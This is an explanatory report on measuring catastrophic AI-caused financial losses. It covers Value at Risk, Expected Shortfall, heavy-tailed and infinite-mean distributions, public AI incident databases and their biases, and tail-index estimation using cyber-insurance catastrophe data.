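# Tail-risk measures for catastrophic AI losses: when estimates are stable and when they are not

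## Tail-risk measures, heavy tails and the meaning of a stable estimate

A tail-risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of possible losses into one number describing the worst of them. Banks and insurers use such numbers to decide how much capital to hold against a bad year, and most of the theory comes from finance. Anyone who insures, regulates or develops AI systems may need a similar estimate of how large, in dollars, the worst losses caused by AI could be. Because the worst losses are rare, the estimate may rest on a handful of incidents, and one more incident may multiply it many times over. As Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) point out in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, an institution that sets its capital by such an estimate has to pay to adjust each time the estimate changes.

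### Two measures and a hundred losses

A loss X is the harm from an incident or a year, expressed as a positive number, so larger is worse. Finance papers usually count profits as positive, so their formulas need a change of sign before they apply to losses. The distribution of X gives the probability P(X ≤ t) that the loss is at most t, for every amount t. The quantile at level p is the smallest t for which that probability is at least p.

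Value at Risk (VaR) at level p is simply this quantile. VaR at the 99% level is the loss that only 1% of cases exceed. Expected Shortfall (ES) at level p is the average loss in the worst 1 − p of cases, or in symbols

ES(p) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from p to 1.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, described VaR as the smallest loss among the worst 5% of cases and ES as the average loss among them. They found it strange that the financial industry mostly asked about the smallest loss.

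Take 100 invented AI incidents with these losses:

| Number of incidents | Loss from each |
|---|---|
| 60 | $10,000 |
| 25 | $50,000 |
| 10 | $200,000 |
| 5 | $500,000, $800,000, $1.2 million, $2.5 million and $10 million |

VaR at the 95% level is the 95th loss when the losses are sorted from smallest to largest, which is $200,000. Five incidents exceed it. Acerbi and Tasche's rule for samples instead takes the smallest of those five, $500,000, so the choice of convention matters with so few losses. ES at the 95% level is the average of the top five, $15 million divided by five, or $3 million. At the 99% level, VaR is $2.5 million and ES is $10 million, but that ES is based on a single incident.

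Now suppose the costliest incident had cost $1 billion instead of $10 million, with the other 99 unchanged. VaR at the 95% level is still $200,000, but ES at the same level rises by a factor of 67, from $3 million to $201 million. The average of all 100 losses rises from $188,500 to about $10.1 million.

VaR can be unstable too. In the original list, raising the level from 95% to 95.1% lifts VaR from $200,000 to $500,000, because the list contains nothing in between, while ES rises only from $3 million to about $3.05 million. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that ES, unlike VaR, always changes continuously with the level. The billion-dollar loss left VaR unchanged because VaR does not depend on how large the losses above it are, which should worry anyone interested in catastrophes.

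### What a convex risk measure requires

Rather than argue over particular formulas, theorists have listed the properties that a sensible measure ought to have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, began this approach, and Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, were among those who loosened the original list into the one now in general use. A convex risk measure ρ assigns a number ρ(X) to each loss X so that:

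- if X ≤ Y in every scenario, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y): a larger loss never gets a smaller number;
- ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m for any certain amount m: one more certain dollar of loss adds one dollar;
- ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for any λ between 0 and 1: a mixture of two positions never gets a number above the weighted average of their separate numbers.

Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, read ρ(X) as a capital requirement, the smallest amount of money that makes a position acceptable to a supervisor when added to it. The dollar-for-dollar rule makes this reading possible. Artzner and colleagues' stricter "coherent" measures must also scale in proportion to the loss. Föllmer and Weber find this questionable, because an acceptable position would then remain acceptable at any size.

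ES is a convex risk measure. VaR is not, because it fails the mixing condition, as a small example shows. Suppose each of two firms independently has a 4% chance of a $10 million loss and otherwise loses nothing. An insurer that covers one firm in full has a 95% VaR of zero, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. An insurer that covers half of each firm has a 7.84% chance of paying at least $5 million, so its VaR is $5 million. Spreading the risk therefore raises VaR, while ES falls from $8 million to $5.16 million. Acerbi and Tasche compared using VaR to reading the temperature off a barometer, and declined to call it a risk measure because of failures like this.

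A risk measure is law-invariant if ρ(X) = ρ(Y) whenever X and Y have the same distribution, so its value depends only on how probable each size of loss is. VaR and ES are both law-invariant, which makes it possible to estimate them from a sample of losses. The plug-in estimate gives each of n losses a probability of 1/n and computes the measure as though those losses were the whole distribution. Every figure computed above from the 100 incidents is a plug-in estimate. The same method works on losses from a computer simulation.

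Law-invariant risk measures require the user to accept a single loss distribution and have access to it through past losses or a simulation. Convex risk measures do not require this in general. Föllmer and Weber describe measures that take a set of plausible probability models, compute the expected loss under each, subtract a penalty for less credible models and report the worst result. Such a measure suits a subject with little history, but someone has to choose the models and penalties, and a list of incidents cannot determine those choices.

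### Heavy tails and infinite means

How badly a plug-in estimate can behave depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows. A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which it falls roughly as a power of the loss. The standard case is the Pareto distribution,

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α for x ≥ θ,

where θ is the smallest loss to which the formula applies and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare; with α = 2 it is a hundred times as rare. Some authors, among them Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is α + 1. A reader who mixes up the two will judge a tail to be much lighter or heavier than it is.

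Extreme values are much rarer under a normal distribution, the bell curve, than under a power law. Suppose a yearly figure exceeds some amount once in 1,000 years on average. If the figure follows a normal distribution and is measured from its centre, it exceeds twice that amount about once in three billion years. If it follows a power law, it does so once in 4,000 years when α = 2 and once in 2,000 years when α = 1. Newman illustrates the contrast with people's heights and town populations. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city had at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

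When the tail index α is 2 or less, losses have no finite variance, so the usual margins of error for an average do not apply. The mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less.

We can see why the mean can be infinite if we divide the possible losses into bands, each running from some amount to ten times that amount. At α = 1, the losses in each band are ten times as large as in the band below and ten times as rare, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, about 2.3θ. The bands continue without end, so the mean is infinite. At α = 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one before. At α = 1.5, each adds a little under a third of what the one before adds, and the mean is 3θ. For any α above 1, the mean is αθ/(α − 1), which is 2θ at α = 2, 11θ at α = 1.1 and 101θ at α = 1.01.

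The average of any list of real losses is finite. But Newman explains that when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean, the average of one sample is no guide to the average of the next. The largest loss causes much of this instability. His rough rule is that the largest of n losses will be about the size that a single loss has a 1-in-n chance of exceeding, which is θ × n^(1/α). At α = 0.7 this gives about 720θ for 100 losses and about 518,000θ for 10,000. That one loss makes the larger sample's average several times higher, even though the total is divided by a hundred times as many losses.

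Infinite-mean distributions arise both in simple calculations and in models of real losses. For example, dividing 1 by a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 gives a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give that example and collect many from real catastrophes, including estimates of α of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents. They also report a result that is hard to reconcile with the mixing condition. For independent Pareto losses with the same α of 1 or less, holding half of each of two losses is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold as holding the whole of one. The idea that spreading risk is prudent, which is the main reason for preferring convex measures to VaR, assumes that the mean is finite.

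### Three things that "stable" can mean

People who call a risk estimate stable may mean that the measure is finite, that the estimate converges to the true value as data accumulate, or that it changes little when the data or the model is slightly wrong. A measure can have one of these properties without having another.

Whether a tail-risk measure is finite depends on the true loss distribution. For a Pareto distribution, VaR(p) = θ × (1 − p)^(−1/α), which is finite for every α. ES is α/(α − 1) times VaR when α is above 1, so it is twice VaR at α = 2 and eleven times VaR at α = 1.1. At α = 1 and below, ES is infinite. Chen and Wang extend the point from ES to convex risk measures in general, which are infinite for losses with an infinite mean and so cannot serve as capital requirements for them. An analyst may never notice that ES is infinite, because a plug-in estimate treats the largest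 recorded loss as the largest possible one and is therefore always finite.

The plug-in estimate of ES approaches the true value as the record grows, provided that the expected loss is finite and the losses are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) give the argument. If the mean is infinite, the sample average grows without limit. Even when the estimate converges, it can do so too slowly to be useful. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, eight times as much when α = 1.5, and about 2,000 times as much when α = 1.1. The errors also tend to be on the low side. For a power law like the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the cases make up four fifths of the total, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the share of observations below the true mean at 92%, so a short record will usually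 make losses look smaller than they are.

The remaining sense is robustness, which Krätschmer and colleagues describe informally as the stability of the estimate when the distribution that produces the data changes slightly. An estimate can converge without being robust. With α = 1.5, for example, the mean is finite and sample averages approach it, but moving a probability of 1 in 10,000 from small losses to a loss of $1 trillion raises the mean by about $100 million. Yet in 99 out of 100 samples of 100 incidents, that loss would not appear and the data would look the same as before.

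Errors in the model have similar effects, and they affect VaR as well as ES. At the 99% level, lowering the estimate of α from 0.7 to 0.6 raises VaR from about 720θ to 2,150θ, and lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 raises ES from about 278θ to 724θ. More robustness is not always better, because a measure that stays the same however the tail changes contains no information about the tail. Krätschmer and colleagues therefore grade measures by their degree of robustness instead of classifying them as robust or not robust.

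### Assuming a largest loss

One appealing response is bounded-loss modelling, which assumes that no loss can exceed a cap M. The assumption is plausible because there is only so much money in the world to lose. Chen and Wang concede this, but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better. The assumption is also mathematically convenient, because much of the theory is simplest for bounded positions, though Föllmer and Knispel's *Convex Risk Measures* moves to larger classes because many practical applications involve unbounded ones.

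If a loss X never exceeds a cap M, a convex risk measure ρ assigns it a finite value, because monotonicity gives ρ(X) ≤ ρ(M) and translation invariance gives ρ(M) = ρ(0) + M. The estimate also converges as incidents accumulate, because a bounded loss has a finite mean, but this may take longer than a human lifetime. If losses near M occur once in 10,000 incidents, a record of 100 incidents will almost certainly contain none.

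It is harder to tell whether a cap M makes the estimate robust. Observed losses establish only a lower bound on M, the largest loss so far. By the usual measure of distance between distributions, every uncapped distribution has a capped one arbitrarily close to it, so no finite record can establish that the cap is real. The analyst has to base M on other information, and Chen and Wang warn that putting bounds on an infinite-mean model may give "varying or even misleading results". The estimate may now depend on M as heavily as it used to depend on the largest incident.

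## Defining the loss and assembling incident data

Before anyone can estimate a tail or put a cap on it, someone has to decide what counts as the loss. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that had allegedly used voice-cloning software to take at least US$28.32 million from more than 20,000 people since 2022. The case is Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms from AI. Its loss could be any of these figures:

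| What the analyst counts | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything the victims lost | $28.3 million |
| The average victim's loss | about $1,400 |
| One year's losses, if the ring took the money evenly over four years | about $7.1 million |
| The part due to AI, if the ring would have taken four fifths as much without it | about $5.7 million |
| The insurers' share, if all victims lost the same amount and had policies with a $1,000 deductible | about $8.3 million |
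| The software developer's loss, if nobody sues | zero |
| Deaths | none reported |

Only the total and the number of victims come from the case. The conditions in the other rows are illustrations.

The ring deployed the AI itself and made a profit. A legitimate company whose AI agent deletes a customer's data would bear some of the loss and might owe the customer the rest. The public also pays for things the table omits, such as the police investigation. Recording the full loss to everyone is safest, because an analyst can work out one party's share from the contracts and the law but can rarely work out the full loss from one share.

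If incidents are independent and heavy-tailed, α is about the same for losses per incident and losses per year, because a terrible year is usually a year with one terrible incident. The tail estimate depends much more on what counts as one incident, and losses with a common cause should be counted together. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose a faulty update to one such model costs 1,000 firms $1 million each. A list of 1,000 separate $1 million losses has no tail, but counting them as one incident puts a $1 billion loss in the data.

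An incident dataset must either count deaths separately or assign them a dollar value. A fatal crash may involve little direct financial loss, so a dataset that records only dollar losses would rank it below a small fraud.

The baseline is the hardest choice, because nobody can observe the scam that would have happened without the software. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a baseline because only the additional harm depends on that decision, but an insurer may not need one, since it pays whatever the policy covers.

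### What the public collections hold

By mid-November 2026, the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828. The rate of new entries is a poor guide to the rate of harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's count for November 2025 to January 2026. But the later batch includes a cluster from Kosovo, added because Atherton noticed manipulated election videos there and then searched back through the local press. Some entries also concern events from years earlier.

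The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The tracker takes them all from the AI Incident Database and adds classifications and severity ratings, so an analyst who pools the two collections will count the same events twice.

The largest collection is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, with about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. Software compiles it from news supplied by Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A "hazard" here is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and many are warnings. Entries from the first two days of December include a €155 million claim against OpenAI, a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic and a prediction that advanced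 AI could destroy up to $500 trillion in asset values. A program that extracted the amounts of money from these entries would record the prediction as the largest loss.

### Severity ratings in place of dollars

Because most reports give no usable loss amount, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates severity instead, on a scale it describes as running from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents, which also contains some ratings of 0. Each incident has three ratings for each of ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial, environmental and privacy harm. The three ratings cover direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5.

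Giudici and colleagues point out that such labels rank incidents without showing how far apart they are. They therefore counted the incidents at each rating and measured how unevenly the incidents were spread across the ratings. Environmental harm was the most concentrated, with an index of 0.4612. The index would be 0.4619 if every incident had the same rating, so nearly all the incidents share one environmental rating, and it is a low one. The researchers warn that a high index does not mean greater severity.

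The ratings are uncertain. A language model assigns them, and in a small test reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for all ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least that well, which is encouraging for automation, but 0.31 is a low standard for the data.

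Even perfect ratings could not identify the tail index, α. Suppose 100 incidents are rated 4 or 5, and ten of those are rated 5. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution, α is the logarithm of 100/10 divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the smallest loss rated 5 and the smallest loss rated 4. A ratio of 100 gives an α of 0.5, a ratio of 10 gives 1, and a ratio of about 3.2 gives 2. The same ratings are therefore consistent with either an infinite or a finite mean. Disagreement between raters adds to the uncertainty. With a ratio of 10, moving five of the ten incidents rated 5 down to 4 raises α from 1 to 1.3.

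### The open-ended top category

Attaching dollar amounts to the ratings solves part of the problem. In a Delphi study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing the group's. For each AI risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, defines a "severe" financial loss as $100 million to $10 billion and a "catastrophic" one as $100 billion to "$10T+".

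A loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The gap appeared when the floor of the catastrophic level was raised from $10 billion, after a pilot with six experts showed that this was too low because some risks already caused more damage each year. As evidence, Saeri and colleagues cited GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, which puts the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year. That figure is also above the new floor. It is a yearly total that includes crime unrelated to AI, so whether a catastrophe has already happened depends on the period and baseline chosen.

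The top level has no upper limit, so the experts' answers don't determine the expected loss. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a loss above $100 billion. If such losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, they average $300 billion and add $30 billion to the expected loss. With α = 1.1 they add $110 billion, and with α of 1 or less they add an infinite amount. We can't infer α from the experts' answers, because a loss of $100 billion and a loss of $10 trillion count as the same level.

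An analyst also cannot turn the experts' answers into probabilities of dollar losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if governments and companies take no further measures. But that harm could take any of ten forms, and the scale does not weigh them consistently. The "substantial" level starts at one death or $1 million and the catastrophic level at a million deaths or $100 billion, so the implied dollar value of a death falls from $1 million to $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move a risk across the 10% line.

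### Which way each defect pushes the estimate

Real dollar amounts bring their own problems. The 100 invented incidents from the previous section, which have an average loss of $188,500 and a worst loss of $10 million, show how large the effects can be.

*Selective reporting* can make the tail look heavier or lighter than it is. If large losses attract more press coverage, they are overrepresented in the record and the tail looks too heavy. For example, when a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded, a true α of 1.5 looks like 1.2. This distortion disappears above the size at which every loss is recorded. If companies hide their worst failures, the tail looks too light. Trout and colleagues note that companies have reputational reasons not to disclose failures, and suspect that underreporting is growing as AI becomes routine. In both cases the yearly total is too low because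 some losses are missing.

Adding 100 *near misses* to the record, each with a loss of zero, halves the average loss to about $94,000 and lowers VaR at the 99% level from $2.5 million to $1.2 million. It does not change an estimate of α from the largest losses, because the number of losses above $1 million stays at three. Near misses are still worth keeping under a separate label, since some of them could have become the largest losses in the record.

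*Duplicates* usually make the tail look heavier, because large events produce more reports. If the $10 million incident appears twice, ES at the 95% level rises from $3 million to about $4.9 million. Automated matching misses some duplicates. Trout and colleagues found four disputes entered twice in a database of 415 AI lawsuits, including one defamation claim against OpenAI with entries for a state and a federal court. Splitting one large event among several entries makes the tail look lighter.

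*Insurance terms* clip losses at both ends. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write the part of a loss S that a policy covers as

min(max(S − D, 0), C),

where D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. With a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $5 million for each incident, 85 of the 100 invented incidents lead to no payment. The average payment for the other 15 is about $707,000, nearly four times the average loss across all the incidents. At the other end, the $10 million loss becomes a payment of $5 million, and ES at the 95% level falls from $3 million to $1.92 million. If that loss had been $1 billion, the insurer's payments would have been exactly the same. The limit is a real cap on what the insurer owes, but an analyst who treats the payments as losses will mistake it for a cap on the harm.

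Old incidents become less relevant as AI systems change. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, which would mean roughly 500-fold growth in three years. They also see the worst incidents becoming more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A record dominated by older systems is therefore likely to make the tail look too light. It may also make failures look too frequent, if newer systems fail less often per use.

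### Incidents per unit of use

*Changing exposure* has a similar effect. The number of incidents can rise simply because more people use AI, just as road deaths rise with traffic. Trout and colleagues wanted a measure like deaths per vehicle-mile, so in an appendix they used public data to build an index for 2023 to 2025.

Their measure of incidents averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The companies' disclosures include banned accounts, content moderation and reports of child abuse material. The measure of use averages user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. Each series starts at 1 in 2023 where data exist.

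By 2025 the incident measure had risen to 3.77 and the usage measure to 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. When Trout and colleagues recalculated this ratio leaving out one source at a time, it ended between 11% and 31% of its starting value. When they left out two sources at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception used only the companies' disclosures, which lack most of the figures for 2023.

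Leaving out sources shows whether the result depends on one of them, but it cannot detect a bias that affects several, such as underreporting. The incident measure also combines actual harm with harm the companies prevented. Trout and colleagues found that the ratio of OpenAI's disclosures to its own message counts fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. They suspect that better detection hides part of OpenAI's improvement. They describe the overall finding as directional and say it does not show the absolute level of risk or the distribution of losses.

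If the index tracks real incidents, there were 3.77 times as many in 2025 as in 2023. By Newman's rule for the largest of n losses, the worst loss of the year would then be 3.8 times as large when α is 1 and 6.7 times as large when α is 0.7, even if the average incident had become no more severe.

### Borrowing data from similar losses

Insurers usually estimate tail losses from their own claims. Xu and colleagues say that no history of settled claims for AI agents exists yet, so they tested their pricing method on simulated incidents and on records of agents at work. They also used 10,037 incidents from VCDB, a public database of security breaches, to check which types of loss the method covered. Anyone estimating tail losses from AI faces the same shortage and may use data on cyber insurance claims or computer outages, or estimates of cybercrime, instead.

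GovAI, a research organisation, reviewed 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and then made its own. It used data on security spending and surveys of British businesses and American individuals, which it scaled up to the whole world. GovAI estimates that individuals lose about $200 billion in total, businesses lose about the same amount, and additional defence costs another $100 billion. The 90% interval for the combined total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

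This baseline is useful for setting thresholds. A 20% increase would be $100 billion, enough to reach the level at which some AI companies say they would need further safeguards. But GovAI also concludes that the data are too incomplete to detect such an increase directly. And a total alone isn't enough to estimate α, because $500 billion could come from many small thefts or a few very large ones.

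Cyber claims and outages do have individual loss amounts, so an analyst can estimate a tail index from them. Applying that index to AI assumes that large losses arise in the same way. A cloud outage is a reasonable proxy for a service failure at an AI model provider, because both interrupt many customers at once and end when the service returns, but it is a poor proxy for an AI agent making wrong payments, because those losses continue until somebody notices. Both datasets must also measure the same party's loss, before any deductible or limit, and the cyber or outage data must include losses as large as those that matter for AI.

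An analyst can take the tail index α from cyber claims but estimate the number of incidents from AI data. Checking the borrowed α against AI losses is harder. Among losses above $1 million, an α of 1 implies that one in ten exceeds $10 million, and an α of 0.7 implies that one in five does. With only ten AI losses above $1 million on record, the analyst would be trying to distinguish one expected loss above $10 million from two.

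### A minimum record

The tracker's export already has fields for the alleged developer and deployer, the harmed parties, the year, the number of people affected and missing information. A record meant for tail estimation should contain at least the following:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Event | One number for each underlying cause, with links to every report and related incident |
| Dates | When the harm began and ended, and when the case entered the record |
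| Outcome | Harm, near miss or warning |
| Full loss | Lowest, best and highest estimates in dollars, before insurance, with the price year |
| Basis of the amount | Payment, court claim or outside estimate |
| Who bore it | Shares of the developer, the deployer, insurers and the public |
| Insurance terms | Deductible, limit, and whether the loss reached the limit |
| Deaths and injuries | Numbers, separate from the dollar loss |
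| Role of AI | System and version, what it did, and the likely loss without it |
| Exposure | Users, tasks or transactions during the same period |
| Selection | How the case came to light, and the loss size above which the collection aims to include every case |

Even a wide range of dollar amounts is better than a rating, because a loss of "$2 million to $20 million" can still be placed on the scale that α describes. The last field needs particular care because an analyst can estimate α using only the losses above a chosen amount. A complete list of losses above $1 million is therefore more useful for this purpose than a much longer list with unknown gaps.

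## Estimating how heavy the tail is

There are still too few AI losses with dollar amounts to estimate the tail index α, so the best evidence comes from older risks, especially cyber attacks.

### Ranking the losses and fitting the tail

The usual procedure ranks the losses from largest to smallest and sets a threshold u above which they seem to follow a power law. If k losses X₁, …, Xₖ exceed u, the Hill estimate of the tail index is

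α = k / [ln(X₁/u) + … + ln(Xₖ/u)].

The Hill estimate of α is one divided by the average logarithm of the ratio of each loss above the threshold u to u itself. The further these losses spread above u, the smaller the estimate. In the invented record of 100 incidents, five losses exceed a threshold of $200,000, and they are 2.5, 4, 6, 12.5 and 50 times the threshold. The average logarithm is 2.11, so the estimate is 0.47. Raising the costliest incident from $10 million to $1 billion multiplied ES by 67, but it lowers the Hill estimate only to 0.33, because the formula uses the logarithm of each ratio.

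The choice of threshold has a larger effect. With u at $500,000 the estimate is 0.67, and at $800,000 it is 0.74. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary losses that do not follow the power law, and one that is too high leaves too few losses to average. Chen and Wang describe the usual remedy, a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every k. The analyst looks for a stretch where the estimate hardly changes, usually within the largest 1% to 5% of losses. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the plot levels off near the top 5%, at an α of about 0.85, but for AT&T stock data it never levels off.

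Software can choose the threshold automatically, but different rules can give different thresholds. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, compared 12 such rules in simulations, then applied the two that performed best to 12,551 operational losses caused by negligence. One rule kept the largest 353 losses and gave a Hill estimate of 1.13, with a 95% interval of 1.01 to 1.25. The other kept the largest 1,179 and gave 0.85, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.90. The first interval implies a finite mean and the second an infinite one.

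Eling and colleagues found in simulations that the Hill estimates also tended to be too low, so they preferred a regression of ln(rank − ½) on ln(loss), in which the slope is −α. For the negligence losses, the regression brought the two estimates closer together, to 1.11 and 0.98, but they still fell on either side of 1.

Another standard method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, the amounts by which losses exceed u:

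P(X − u > y, given that X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, α is 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. A ξ of zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that losses have a maximum. Analysts usually fit β and ξ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies the formula. If the distribution of the excesses settles into any shape as the threshold rises, that shape is the one this formula describes. If β equals ξu, the formula reduces to the ordinary Pareto distribution. Otherwise the fitted curve can bend just above the threshold, where the Hill estimate assumes an exact power law.

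### How many large losses are enough

*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) gives the large-sample result that implies the usual standard error for a Hill estimate of α, about α/√k, where k is the number of tail losses used. For an estimate of 0.9 from 25 tail losses, the standard error is 0.9/5, or 0.18, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.25. Because the interval includes values both below and above 1, the expected loss could be infinite or finite.

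An analyst needs at least 324 tail losses for an α estimate of 0.9 to be two standard errors below 1, because 2 × 0.9/√324 = 0.1. If the tail is the largest 5% of the record, the full record must contain about 6,500 losses with dollar amounts, over three times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database. The number of tail losses needed rises as the estimate gets closer to 1, from 22 for an estimate of 0.7 to 1,444 for 0.95.

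The formula assumes independent losses and an exact power law above the threshold. It leaves out the error from choosing the threshold badly, so the two intervals for the negligence losses could both look precise and still not overlap.

### Why the mean-excess plot fails

Analysts often check a generalised Pareto fit with a mean-excess plot. For each threshold v, the plot shows how far losses above v exceed it on average. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the true mean excess is v/(α − 1), which rises linearly with v, so analysts take a straight, rising plot as a sign of a good fit.

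When α is 1 or less, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold. The plot still looks normal, because the average of a finite list of losses is always finite. In the invented record, the mean excess rises from $2.8 million at a threshold of $200,000 to $7.5 million at a threshold of $2.5 million. The five points lie near a line with a slope of about 2.1, which would imply an α of about 1.5 and a finite mean. But the Hill estimates of α from the same losses were all below 0.75. Chen and Wang point to a newer check by the statistician Klar that works whether or not the mean is finite.

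### Power law or something lighter

A Hill or generalised Pareto fit yields an α even if the losses do not follow a power law. They might instead follow a lognormal distribution or a truncated power law, both of which have a finite mean. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. A truncated power law multiplies the power-law density by e^(−λx), so losses far above 1/λ almost never happen.

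A lognormal distribution can look like a power law over the range of observed losses. Suppose the natural logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 3, and 5% of losses exceed some threshold. Losses exceed ten times that threshold about one-sixth as often, as they would under a power law with an α of 0.8. The next tenfold increase in size cuts the probability by a factor of 11, and the one after that by a factor of 19. An analyst with a few hundred losses would see only the first tenfold increase and could easily report an infinite mean, although the lognormal's mean is finite.

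In 2009 Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published what has become the standard way to test for a power law:

1. Try each observed loss as the threshold, fit a power law above it by maximum likelihood, and keep the threshold at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. The distance is the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative probabilities.
2. Generate many artificial samples from the fitted power law, and refit each one in the same way.
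3. Count the share of artificial samples that lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data do. This share is the p-value, and a value below 0.1 counts against the power law.
4. Fit the rival distributions to the same tail and compare how probable each makes the data. The log-likelihood ratio R is positive when the power law does better, and a second p-value measures whether the difference could be chance.

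A high p-value at the third step means only that the data are consistent with a power law, and when there are few losses, the data may also be consistent with the competing distributions.

### The cyber kittens

Insurers worry most about cyber catastrophes, or "cyber cats", in which one cause harms many companies at once. There are too few of these to estimate the tail, so *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) adds smaller events of the same kind, called "kittens", which have at least two victims and a total loss below $1 billion.

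The researchers started from cyber insurance claims filed between 2020 and 2024. They used Google's Gemini, a language model, to classify each claim as isolated or part of a wider event, based on its description, and to name any such event. This produced more than 150 events from over 5,000 claims. The researchers found four errors when they checked 300 of the claims linked to events, and none in 300 of those classed as isolated.

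Claims data cover insured losses after deductibles and limits, and some of the claims were still open. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured each event's size by its number of victims, giving more weight to victims from years with fewer claims. They checked this measure against four known catastrophes. The three largest events by this measure were the breach of MOVEit file-transfer software, the attack on the American health payments company Change Healthcare, and the outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update. The attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, ranked seventh. The costliest events thus rank near the top by victim count, though not in exact order of cost.

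The fitted density exponent is 1.74, so the tail index is 0.74. The p-value is 0.524, which makes a power law plausible. An event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. (The paper's equation for this step has an exponent of −1.74, but its result of 0.183 follows from −0.74; with −1.74 it would be 0.018.)

Henderson and colleagues then drew 10,000 new samples from their events, with replacement, and refitted the distributions to each. The average R was −0.638 against the lognormal and −0.341 against the truncated power law. Both alternatives fitted slightly better than the pure power law, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. That is reasonable for a stress test, but it makes the infinite mean partly an assumption.

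They used the 10,000 fits to estimate how often larger events would occur, and valued an event the size of MOVEit at $2 billion. The last column is the loss divided by the return period, a rough measure of how much events of each size add to the average yearly loss.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss | Mean return period (standard deviation) | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 years (2.9) | $0.48 billion |
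| 10 | $20 billion | 27.8 years (40.2) | $0.72 billion |
| 100 | $200 billion | 205.9 years (621.0) | $0.97 billion |
| 250 | $500 billion | 474.1 years (1,904.4) | $1.05 billion |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906.1 years (4,486.4) | $2.21 billion |

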